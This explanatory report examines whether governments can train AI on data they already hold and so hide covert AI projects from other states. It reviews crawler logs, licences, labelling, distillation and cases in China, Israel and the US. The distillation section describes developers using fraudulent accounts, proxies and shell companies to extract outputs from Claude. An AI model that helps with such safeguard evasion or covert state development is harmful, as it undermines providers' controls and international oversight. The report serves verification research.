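# State-held data as an AI training source that outsiders cannot see

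## Why look at training data to find a hidden AI project?

Training data are the text, images, audio or sensor records from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. Companies that build AI models gather much of this data by copying web pages with crawlers (programs that visit sites automatically) and buying licences to archives. They also hire firms whose workers label examples by hand. Each of these activities involves someone outside the company, such as a website's owner or a publisher, so it can leave a data trace, meaning something an outsider can observe because a developer acquired or prepared training data.

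A government can also train AI on data it already has, including tax files, court judgments, satellite pictures, surveillance footage, intercepted messages and the records of the services it runs, and it can order bodies under its control to hand over more. State-held data are data that a government or a body under its control possesses or can demand without buying them on an open market. These data may reach a developer without any outsider taking part, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether a state is secretly building a powerful AI system.

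### The ingredients of a model

Buchanan summarised machine learning for policymakers in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data" (*The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, 2020, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). In practice, computing power, or compute, means large numbers of specialised chips running for a long time. Algorithms are the procedures that turn examples into a model, including the model's design. People are also needed to write the code and prepare the data, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts talent as a secondary input on which the other three depend.

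According to CSET, OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words to train GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. Their algorithm had around 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and ran for days on high-performance computers.

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text. A token is a unit that is, on average, somewhat shorter than an English word. For each stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Over enough text, the model acquires grammar, facts and a good deal of general ability.

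Developers use data at three stages of building an AI model. The first, pretraining, builds general ability from a very large body of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes a process that takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and billions or trillions of examples. The second, fine-tuning, adapts the model with a much smaller, selected set of data. For instance, a developer might continue training a general model on radiological images. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from the output of a stronger model.

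Testing a model, called evaluation, requires questions or records that were not in its training data. If test questions get into the training set, which researchers call contamination, the scores no longer measure ability. Developers usually alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the model does what they want.

A thousand examples of a few thousand tokens each come to a few million tokens, while a pretraining corpus may run to trillions. An outsider might notice somebody gathering trillions of tokens from other people's websites, but a thousand examples could be collected on one laptop.

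### Why a government might go looking

A covert project is AI development that a state hides from other states or from the parties to an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes the hardest case, in which a state with good security and secret data centres runs a project that inspectors don't know exists. Scher calls this a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

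Researchers who fear catastrophe from such systems have proposed treaties that would cap or halt their development. No such treaty exists yet, and one obstacle is that a state has little reason to give up an advantage if it cannot tell whether its rivals have done the same. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call for warning signs that would very probably reveal cheating before the cheating state gains a meaningful advantage. Verification has supporters in both the US and China. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that it could widen the scope for the two countries to cooperate. The two governments have agreed to something more modest, a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

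Early warning of a rival's AI project is useful even when no state has agreed to limit AI development. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China keep competing but declare their large training runs to each other, so that neither has to plan for a surprise. But Daley notes that a state that expects a small lead to become permanent gains nothing by revealing it and would rather hide it. Observers would then have to rely on national technical means, the methods by which one state monitors another without its consent, such as satellites and signals intelligence.

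Timing is one reason to look at training data. As Daley points out, an agreement that detects a forbidden training run only after somebody has finished and copied the model provides information but no warning. Developers collect and clean their data before pretraining starts, so any data trace could appear before most of the training computation is done.

### Indirect indicators

A photograph of an undeclared data centre shows part of the hidden project itself, whereas an indirect indicator is an observation that such a project would tend to produce but that other activities also produce.

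A hidden AI project might leave signs in its hiring, spending and data acquisition. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, few enough that an intelligence service might notice some disappearing. (Scher's later estimate, for AI research alone, is thousands or tens of thousands.) AI projects are also expensive, so a covert one might leave a money trail through purchases of chips and data-centre equipment, although Wasil and colleagues note that shell companies can obscure it. All of these signs have innocent explanations, since banks hire machine-learning engineers and ordinary companies license news archives.

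Nuclear inspectors have long worked with similar clues. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reference work, the Physical Model, that lists the signs of each step in producing nuclear material and grades each sign as strong, medium or weak according to how specific it is to that step. Reed and Feldman (2021), in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value*, argue that inspectors should also consider how necessary an item is. For example, engineers can make the rotors of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from either maraging steel or carbon fibre. Neither material is essential, so an inspector who finds no carbon fibre has learned little.

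Data acquisition seems a doubtful sign of a secret AI project. Many firms crawl the web, so crawling is not specific to secret projects. And although every project needs data, a project may be able to avoid acquiring it where outsiders can see, much as a centrifuge builder can avoid using carbon fibre.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a clue as how many times more probable an observation is if a hidden project exists than if it does not. In an invented example, an unexplained burst of data buying would turn up in 8 of every 10 countries with a hidden project and in 2 of every 10 without one, which gives a ratio of 4. An analyst who started with a 10% suspicion should move to about 31% on finding the burst, and to about 3% after a proper search that found nothing. If state-held data let most hidden projects avoid buying, so that the burst turned up in only 2 of every 10 countries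 that have one, the ratio would drop to 1 and the analyst would stay at 10% whatever the search found. As well as losing a warning sign, the analyst could no longer take reassurance from a search that found nothing.

### Why data are harder to follow than chips

Most published plans for finding hidden AI projects, such as the one in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), focus heavily on chips because of their physical limits. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. And while one developer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it.

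Few firms can make frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks: TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. This concentration makes it possible to count the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. That leaves a large gap of 4.5 million, but nobody could compile even so rough a record of the world's text and who holds it.

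*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, classes both AI training corpora and open government data as non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Ten ministries can work from the same archive at once. A copy costs almost nothing to make, and it survives the deletion of the original. Text also takes up little space. GPT-3's 540 gigabytes of training text would fit on a portable drive, and ten trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, come to about 40 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of hard disks. Video takes up much more. At two megabits a second, 10,000 cameras record more than 200 terabytes a day, so a large surveillance archive needs its own facility.

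Sastry and colleagues compare AI inputs on four properties: how easily outsiders can detect them, how easily an owner can shut others out, how easily they can be measured, and how few suppliers there are. Compute rates high on all four. Data rate low on detection and concentration of supply, and medium on the other two. The medium rating for shutting others out covers both published datasets, which owners mostly can no longer control, and unpublished ones, which they can keep private. A government can therefore copy a state archive freely within its own ranks while keeping it closed to everyone else.

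Even lawful companies disclose little about their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outsiders can rarely see what a model learned from, so they have to watch for the acquisition of the data instead.

Weaker clues such as training data are appealing because watching chips alone leaves gaps. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a state might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding one does not reveal which models its owner trains there. Most data centres mix AI with other work. Scher regards data centres and chips as the only input with a notable physical footprint, but adds that AI research needs relatively few of them.

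### The hypothesis and its four parts

The hypothesis is that a developer whose own state supplies its training data does not need to crawl, license or buy it. No outside party would be involved, so getting the data would leave no trace outside the state, and other states would lose one clue that the project exists. Any of these steps could be wrong, and the possible errors come down to four questions.

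*Do states hold suitable data?* Even an enormous archive can be unsuitable for training if it consists of paper forms, repeated boilerplate or photographs without descriptions. Suitability also depends on the model's purpose. A model that identifies vehicles from the air needs aerial photographs, which armed forces have in large numbers, while a general-purpose model needs a wide variety of prose, computer code, mathematics and conversation. State data is also spread across many offices, some of which may refuse to share theirs with the others.

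Whether a state holds enough data can depend on the stage of AI development. A body of records far too small for pretraining may be ample for fine-tuning or for a private set of test questions. The relevant amount is what remains after cleaning. GPT-3's engineers discarded much of the data they gathered, and a state that filtered its files as strictly would also end up with less usable data than the raw total.

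Using state-held data for training can leave other traces. Somebody has to find the files, remove duplicates, label examples and move the result to the machines that do the training. A government may need contractors or new staff for this, or new rules that let one agency read another's records. Some governments also advertise their data programmes. An observer who cannot see a licence agreement might still find a procurement notice.

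Losing the trace left by acquiring data matters only if that trace was useful evidence of a secret project. If many technology firms leave the same trace, its likelihood ratio is low and it reveals little. The loss also depends on what a secret project could do without a state archive. It could still avoid buying data by downloading a public dataset, as many others do, or by starting from an open-weight model, a trained model whose parameters anyone can download, run and fine-tune. If those routes are just as hard to see and good enough for the project's purpose, state-held data take nothing away from the observer. If they are easier to see or fall short of what the project needs, the archive may be what keeps the project hidden, and an observer would have to rely even more on chips, electricity, money and people.

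## What traces do crawling, licensing and labelling leave?

A data trace helps expose a covert project if people looking for such projects can see the trace, identify the developer from it, and connect it to a particular training run. Most traces don't meet all three conditions.

### Crawling

A crawler works through a list of web addresses, requesting each page, saving the text and adding any links it finds to the list. The web server, the computer that holds the site, normally logs each request. The log entry records the time, the page requested, the IP address (the network address the request came from) and the user agent, a short text the visiting program sends to identify itself. OpenAI's training crawler is called GPTBot, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, runs one called Bytespider.

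The log also shows how quickly each visitor requests pages. A human reader opens a few pages and pauses, while a crawler may fetch thousands in an hour, so a site owner can often recognise an automated visitor even if it declares a false name. Finding out who sent it is harder, because the IP address may lead only to a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers.

Website owners use a text file called robots.txt to list the pages that each named crawler should leave alone. Compliant crawlers check the file first, but nothing forces a crawler to obey it. TechnologyChecker (2026) reported that Cloudflare's September 2026 snapshot of 4,242 such files had 3.83 rules blocking Bytespider for every rule allowing it, compared with 1.60 for GPTBot.

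The only sure way to keep a crawler out is to refuse its requests, and many site owners leave this to a content-delivery network. Such a company stores copies of its customers' sites around the world and answers visitors on their behalf, so it sees traffic to many sites. Cloudflare, one of these companies, serves more than 20% of the web, according to its employees Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Cloudflare tells each customer which AI companies are crawling the customer's site and publishes totals for everyone else. Websites refused 17.1% of AI-bot requests in October 2026, up from 9.6% in July, according to SEOmator's *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data.

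The totals make crawling by Chinese firms visible, up to a point. In Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025), Bytespider's share of requests from AI-only crawlers fell from 37.3% in July 2024 to 5.8% in July 2025, when TikTokSpider accounted for another 0.7%. A wider count that includes search engines put the Chinese search company Baidu's crawler at 0.5% in both years. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) has newer figures from Cloudflare's public data, also on the wider count:

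| Crawler | Operator | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | Google | 41.9% | 27.5% | 23.8% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | 8.4% | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 10.3% | 13.9% | 13.2% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 12.2% | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3.0% | 7.9% | 4.1% |

Bytespider's share more than doubled and then halved again within a year. The swing could equally reflect a training run, ByteDance refreshing an old collection, or more refusals. The ranking also varies by network. Akamai (2025), a rival network with different customers, listed Bytespider first among its six busiest AI bots in November 2025, when Cloudflare placed it well down the list.

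DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba all train large language models, yet none of them has a crawler among the 15 AI-only crawlers that Cloudflare ranked in July 2025 or the nine that TechnologyChecker lists for the third quarter of 2026. A company can therefore build well-known models without appearing in the best public record of crawling. These three may crawl under other names, crawl too little to make the lists, or get their text elsewhere.

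A covert project would be even harder to find there, since the 2026 shares count only requests from verified crawlers. Cloudflare verifies a crawler mainly by checking that its IP addresses match a range its operator has published. A program posing as an ordinary browser would not appear in the statistics. It could also use another crawler's name, and Cloudflare warned in 2025 that Anthropic's weak verification made ClaudeBot easy to imitate.

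Outsiders also cannot rely on the published purpose of a crawl, because it depends on what operators declare and how Cloudflare sorts it. TechnologyChecker found that Cloudflare had relabelled its purpose figures twice in three months, which changed training's share of AI crawling in August 2026 from 40% when first published to 48% when queried again in October. Another 39% of requests in that quarter came from mixed-purpose crawlers, which gather pages for both search and AI. A search company could also train a model on pages it had saved years earlier for its index, without sending any new requests.

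Crawling leaves a detailed trace with each site owner and a vaguer one in public. The trace identifies the developer only if the developer is candid. Even then it reveals little about secret projects. Seeing Bytespider in a log confirms that ByteDance collects web pages, which was already known, and is about as likely whether or not ByteDance has a secret project.

### Licences and company filings

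Licensing is easier to follow because the seller often wants people to know about the deal. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University keeps a public tracker of deals and lawsuits involving news publishers, and the research organisation Ithaka S+R has one for academic publishers.

Stock-exchange rules make companies disclose more. When the discussion site Reddit prepared to sell shares in February 2024, its prospectus listed data-licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million, with terms of two to three years. Google announced its own agreement with Reddit the same day. But sellers don't always identify the buyer. The publisher Wiley told investors in 2024 that a large technology company, which it did not name, had paid it $23 million to train models on its academic books.

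A licence can seldom be tied to a particular model, because most run for years and some cover displaying articles in a chatbot's answers as well as, or instead of, training. A secret project could also buy data through an intermediary or from a private company that publishes no accounts. A licence in a developer's own name is therefore good evidence that the developer wants the data, but a developer trying to hide a project would be unlikely to sign one.

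### Lawsuits and disclosure laws

Court cases have exposed data sources that no licence or crawler log revealed. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors who accused it of downloading books in bulk from shadow libraries, websites that share pirated copies. The payment comes to about $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works (Fortune, 2026). Earlier that year the judge had described the downloads, with dates and the names of the libraries, using evidence that Anthropic had to hand over.

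This is as good as any public evidence about one developer's data, but it arrived very late. Anthropic downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, the authors sued in August 2024, and the judge's account appeared in June 2025. Over those years, the public did not know that a company was copying millions of books. A lawsuit also requires a defendant whom somebody already suspects and a court that can compel it to produce records, so nobody can sue over a project they don't know exists.

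Some governments now require disclosure without a lawsuit. Under the European Union's AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's template requires providers to name the large public datasets they used, their crawlers and the periods of collection. They must also list the most heavily scraped web domains (for larger firms, the top 10% by volume) and state whether they licensed data or trained on their users' data.

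California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers who offer generative AI to Californians must post a summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the data include copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022.

These summaries are public, name the developer and concern a particular model, so on paper they pass every test. But developers publish them when they release a product, and a covert project doesn't release one. Both laws also leave out the systems that matter most here. The EU Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and California exempts systems built for such purposes and available only to a federal body. At most, the summaries help an observer learn what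 openly acquired training data normally look like.

### Labelling

Labellers may outline vehicles in a photograph, rank two answers to the same question or write out the solution to a physics problem. Contractors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit them in large numbers through open advertisements. The advertisements rarely name the client, and workers normally sign confidentiality agreements, but outsiders can still see which skills are wanted. A contractor that suddenly advertises for many virologists, or for fluent speakers of a little-used language, is probably helping to train a model in virology or that language.

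Labelling involves so many people that secrecy can break down. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that its journalists had opened thousands of pages of Scale AI's project documents, including work for Google, Meta and xAI, because the firm shared them with workers through Google Docs that anyone could view. An intelligence service could have read the same pages, or signed up its own staff as labellers.

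Some observers argue that changes in labelling demand can reveal changes inside a laboratory. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed about 500 general annotators and announced a large expansion of its specialist team. Soon afterwards workers for Mercor reported that generalists' pay had fallen by about a third. These observers think the simplest explanation is that models had begun to do the generalists' work. If so, a wave of dismissals among specialists could be a warning that a laboratory had a model able to set its own tasks, mark its own answers and learn from the results with little human help.

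The argument has some appeal, since a laboratory that had made such an advance would have obvious reasons to keep quiet about it and to stop paying for expert labour. But demand can also fall because the client is short of money or because expert examples turn out not to help much. A change in a contractor's ownership can reduce demand too. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved to cut their ties with the firm, presumably because they did not want a rival's partner handling their data. Anyone watching Scale AI alone would have seen demand collapse for reasons unrelated to new capabilities. Following many contractors would filter out some of this noise.

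The signal works better for known laboratories than unknown ones, because a fall in demand is visible only against an earlier level, and a project that has been secret from the start has no public history of buying labels. If it does hire an outside contractor, the advertisements will look much like everyone else's. A government that wanted to identify the client would have to find out from the contractor or its staff. Labelling that a state does for its own datasets raises separate questions about procurement.

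### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. The developer sends a stronger model many prompts, saves the replies and uses them for fine-tuning. Developers routinely do this with their own models to produce smaller and cheaper ones. When they use somebody else's model over the internet, its owner can see the text and time of each prompt, the account and IP address it came from, the payment method and technical details of the software making the request.

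In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which it does not sell in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods, and request metadata led to specific researchers at the company. Metadata from the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

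MiniMax's campaign is the most interesting for anyone hoping to detect a hidden project. MiniMax was trying to conceal itself, but Anthropic, an outsider, identified it while it was still gathering data for a model it had not yet released. That left time to act. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. No other trace in this section has a public example as good.

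The accusations grew over the year. Also in February, OpenAI wrote to the US House of Representatives alleging that DeepSeek had repeatedly tried to distil its models (Caixin Global, 2026). The White House made a similar accusation against China in April (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). On 8 September, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) jointly published an advisory naming six Chinese firms. Its central allegation, quoted by CyberScoop, is that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

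Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also published in September, attributes campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and counts exchanges for five of them. Because Anthropic measured them over different periods, the totals are easier to compare as rough daily averages:

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
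| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

The day after the agencies' advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, added that the advisory offered no evidence. Caixin Global reports that the US companies Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter in July asking policymakers not to confuse a standard method with unauthorised extraction.

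Another objection, made in *China's AI Policies* by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, is that US companies credit distillation with the performance of Chinese models even though the companies' own figures, such as the one for DeepSeek, show minimal access. Anthropic's February count for DeepSeek was only about 150,000 exchanges, but the September figure, for two weeks in July, was about 80 times larger. Even a small number of exchanges could matter, because fine-tuning can work with a thousand good examples. It remains unclear how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole.

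The bigger difficulty for outsiders is that only the model's owner holds the logs. Anthropic has explained its methods and published totals but not the underlying records, and it competes with the firms it accuses and supports export controls against China. Other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms, which gives its account some support. Caixin Global says OpenAI and Anthropic championed the US investigation, so the US agencies are a less independent check than they appear. A court could test the evidence, but a Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin that the companies had preferred lobbying to lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

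Even a model's owner may not see who ends up with the answers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to itself. In such cases the users in the log look like ordinary customers of a reseller. Anthropic may have discovered SenseTime's purchases because it also saw the company using Claude to write its distillation software, so a more careful buyer might have gone unnoticed.

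The logs can also reveal state activity by accident. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. One user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, had asked for an analysis of one person's movements using footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek had done the same with requests from engineers building a case-management system for a city police force. These users were analysing state-held data, not training a model on them, but the cases show how such data can reach a foreign company's records when officials or their contractors use a commercial service.

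Distillation may leave fewer visible traces in future. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic claimed in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. If that holds, developers will have more reason to use models they can run themselves.

### Ready-made collections

A developer with no help from any state can avoid most of these traces by using data that others have already gathered. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has copied large parts of the web since 2008 and gives the copies away. Its crawler, CCBot, made only 0.1% of the AI-only crawler requests that Cloudflare saw in July 2025, but any number of developers can train on the pages it collects. Websites' logs record Common Crawl's visit but not who later used the pages. FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl that Hugging Face released in 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens of English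 text, more than a developer would need for many large language models.

Downloading leaves a record with whoever hosts the files, but thousands of students, companies and universities download the same files. A government could also have a university fetch a copy, or take one from a domestic mirror that foreign observers can't monitor. The copy may be years old by the time training starts, so even a perfect record of the transfer wouldn't show when somebody used it.

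A developer can also distil a model without leaving account logs at an outside company, by running an open-weight model on its own machines and having it write, label and grade training examples. Jernite and colleagues count 27 organisations, 15 of them in China, that have published an original open-weight model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. These models' answers may be worse than those of the best closed models, so a project trying to match the frontier still has a reason to risk using Claude or GPT.

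Freely available collections contain few recent articles from publishers that block crawlers, little unpublished expert reasoning and almost no classified imagery. A project that wants these has to buy, commission or steal them, unless it already has them. Data traces are most informative when a project needs unusual data that it cannot download, but a government may already have such data in its own files.

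## Have governments trained AI on data that only they hold?

Several governments have trained AI models on their own data or given companies access to that data. The best-documented cases involve the medical records of most people in England, footage from Chinese police cameras and phone calls that Israel intercepted. The Pentagon has discussed letting AI companies train models on classified military material.

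A developer can get access to state-held data in four ways. A government can do the work in-house, or it can hire a company and give it access to the data under the contract. It can issue a legal order requiring one body to give its files to another. It can also admit approved outsiders to a secure facility, a closed computer system where they can work on the data but can't remove them. The government's choice depends a good deal on the kind of data.

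| Kind of state-held data | Examples | Usual route for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Government records | Tax files, court judgments, patient records | A legal order to collect or share the records, then work in a secure facility |
| Surveillance imagery and voice | Street-camera footage, voice recordings | A contract to supply software to the police |
| Intercepted or classified material | Phone calls, private messages, battlefield assessments | In-house work by an intelligence service, or a secure facility that admits companies |
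| State platform data | Activity on government apps, health insurance systems and city management platforms | A contract to run the platform, or permission to make products from its data |

The kinds overlap. A hospital visit may produce both a patient record and an entry on a state insurance platform, and a recorded voice may come from a police interview or a wiretap. China has formalised the permission in the last row as "authorised operation", in which a government body lets a chosen operator develop and sell products made from public data. The best-documented cases of training come from the other three rows.

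### Police cameras in China

A facial-recognition model turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers. During training, the developer shows the model many pictures of each person and adjusts its parameters until pictures of the same person produce more similar lists than pictures of different people. The model recognizes faces that are badly lit, half-hidden or seen from odd angles better if it has trained on such pictures, which street cameras constantly record. A police force may also have identity photographs to match against the footage, but few private companies do.

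Chinese police forces often buy facial recognition software from private firms, and a firm that serves the police may get to use their video. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied what firms do with that advantage. They identified nearly 8,000 Chinese facial recognition firms and gathered records of the public security contracts the firms had won and the software they had produced. They could not measure how much video firms received under each contract, so they used the police force's capacity to collect video instead. They classed a contract as data-rich if the force had more surveillance cameras per resident than the typical force, and as data-scarce if it had fewer.

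Beraja and colleagues compared each firm's software output before and after a police contract, and then compared the change at firms with data-rich contracts to the change at firms with data-scarce ones. Comparing firms that had contracts with firms that had none would prove little, because good firms win more contracts. Suppose, in an invented example, that firms in both groups had each released four products before their contracts, and that afterwards the data-rich firms released nine each and the data-scarce firms six. Both groups gained, presumably from the money and experience that any police contract brings, so the richer data would account for at most the extra three products. The study's full design, called triple differences, adds another comparison to remove trends that would have happened anyway.

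Firms with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial AI software than firms with data-scarce ones. According to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), the increase came almost immediately and included software for both government and commercial customers. Yang speculated that firms didn't have to choose between putting engineers on police projects and serving other customers, because the same algorithm can serve several purposes. For example, software that recognises faces on a street corner needs little change to recognise them at an office entrance.

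Beraja and colleagues tested whether the data-rich firms did better for reasons other than the data. These firms might already have been growing faster, their contracts might have been worth more, or the cities with the most cameras might have been richer and had more commercial customers. The researchers looked for differences that predated the contracts and controlled for the characteristics of the firms, contracts and places, and found that the data-rich firms still had an advantage.

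The evidence that data made the difference is good but indirect. A police force with thousands of cameras might share very little of its video, and a count of software products doesn't measure how well they work. The finding also concerns a narrow technology for which police footage is close to ideal training material, so it is weak evidence about whether state data would help someone build a language model.

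Beraja and colleagues, three economists working in the United States and Britain, could identify which firms probably had access to Chinese police video because Chinese agencies publish their procurement contracts. They could not see the transfer of the video itself. Trained algorithms can also move between government and commercial uses, as the study points out. A firm could therefore keep benefiting from its model after the contract ended, even if it had deleted all the footage.

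### Intercepted conversations in Israel

An intelligence service can collect data, train a model on them and use the model without showing the data to anyone outside. Unit 8200, the Israeli army's main surveillance unit, tried to build a large language model this way. A joint investigation by +972 Magazine, the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the Guardian revealed the project in March 2025.

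The Israeli army set up a team to explore generative AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. The team first tried to use an existing model, but OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access or let it install the model in its internal, offline system. The army later used OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's cloud service. Existing models could handle standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and formal speech, but not the dialects that Palestinians speak on the phone.

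One source told the journalists that transcripts of phone calls and WhatsApp chats are not online in the quantity that a language model needs. Unit 8200 had collected such conversations for years. A security source said that a caller telling someone to come outside because they are waiting by the school has no intelligence value, but called such a conversation "gold" for training because the model was learning how people talk. According to The Jerusalem Post, officers first had to gather all the spoken Arabic text that the unit had obtained into one place, and the training also covered the military vocabulary of armed groups.

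One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through the surveillance of Palestinians. At 150 words a minute, it would take more than 130 million five-minute calls to supply that many words, but the journalists write of "millions" of conversations. Either the unit had many more calls than "millions" suggests, or a large share of the words came from elsewhere, such as written messages and ordinary Arabic texts. The second possibility fits the project lead's description of "collecting all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic". It remains unclear whether the unit trained its model from scratch or continued training an existing one.

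The army wanted a system that could search large amounts of surveillance material and answer questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, co-head of the Israeli AI company AI21 Labs, said an officer could ask such a system whether two people had ever met. The unit already had smaller language models that transcribed calls, translated them into Hebrew and flagged people who used words associated with "troublemaking". Intelligence sources said these tools had significantly increased arrests in the West Bank. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the new model would learn from the private conversations of people not suspected of any crime and could then help to cast suspicion on them. Language models also make things up, and Campbell warned that their guesses could incriminate people.

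The army's spokesperson declined to answer specific questions, citing the sensitivity of the subject, and neither confirmed nor denied the model's existence. The spokesperson said only that the army uses technological tools through a rigorous process led by professionals. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether anyone had used it.

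Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff was the first to acknowledge the project publicly, at the 2024 DefenseML conference in Tel Aviv, where he presented himself as its lead. The Guardian's version of the story, *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), describes him as a former military intelligence technologist. His lecture attracted little attention. Three Israeli security sources who knew about the work then confirmed it to the journalists, and Goshen confirmed that AI21 employees had taken part during their reserve duty.

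Those reservists were there because the unit lacked expertise. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Unit 8200 brought in people who worked on language models at companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft. One security source said that they supplied knowledge which only a very exclusive group of companies had. The unit had its own text but needed outsiders to teach it how to use it. Its early approach to OpenAI also exposed its plans, since a foreign company learned that an intelligence unit wanted a language model on its own closed network. An observer who knew about the recruitment and the approach to OpenAI could have suspected the project well before March 2025 without knowing anything about the data.

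+972 Magazine reports that the CIA also has a ChatGPT-like system, which it uses to analyse open-source information, and that British agencies are developing their own language models. Former American and British security officials told the journalists that Israel was taking greater risks than either country in bringing AI into intelligence analysis. A secret system run by a state does not necessarily use data that only the state holds, since the CIA tool analyses information that anyone could have read.

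### Classified material in the United States

An AI model can run on a classified network without being trained on the data there. A company copies a finished model onto a closed military network, where analysts type in questions and attach secret documents. The model processes the documents while it composes an answer, but its parameters stay the same, so the next analyst starts with an identical model. Training on the documents changes the parameters. The information then becomes part of the model and may surface in an answer to someone who has no clearance to read the original. Removing a document's influence from a trained model is also much harder than withdrawing the document from a folder.

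In March 2026, MIT Technology Review's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reported that commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude were already answering questions in classified settings, where their uses included analysing targets in Iran. A defence official said the department was also discussing secure environments where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, which could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The official expected this training to make the models more accurate at certain tasks.

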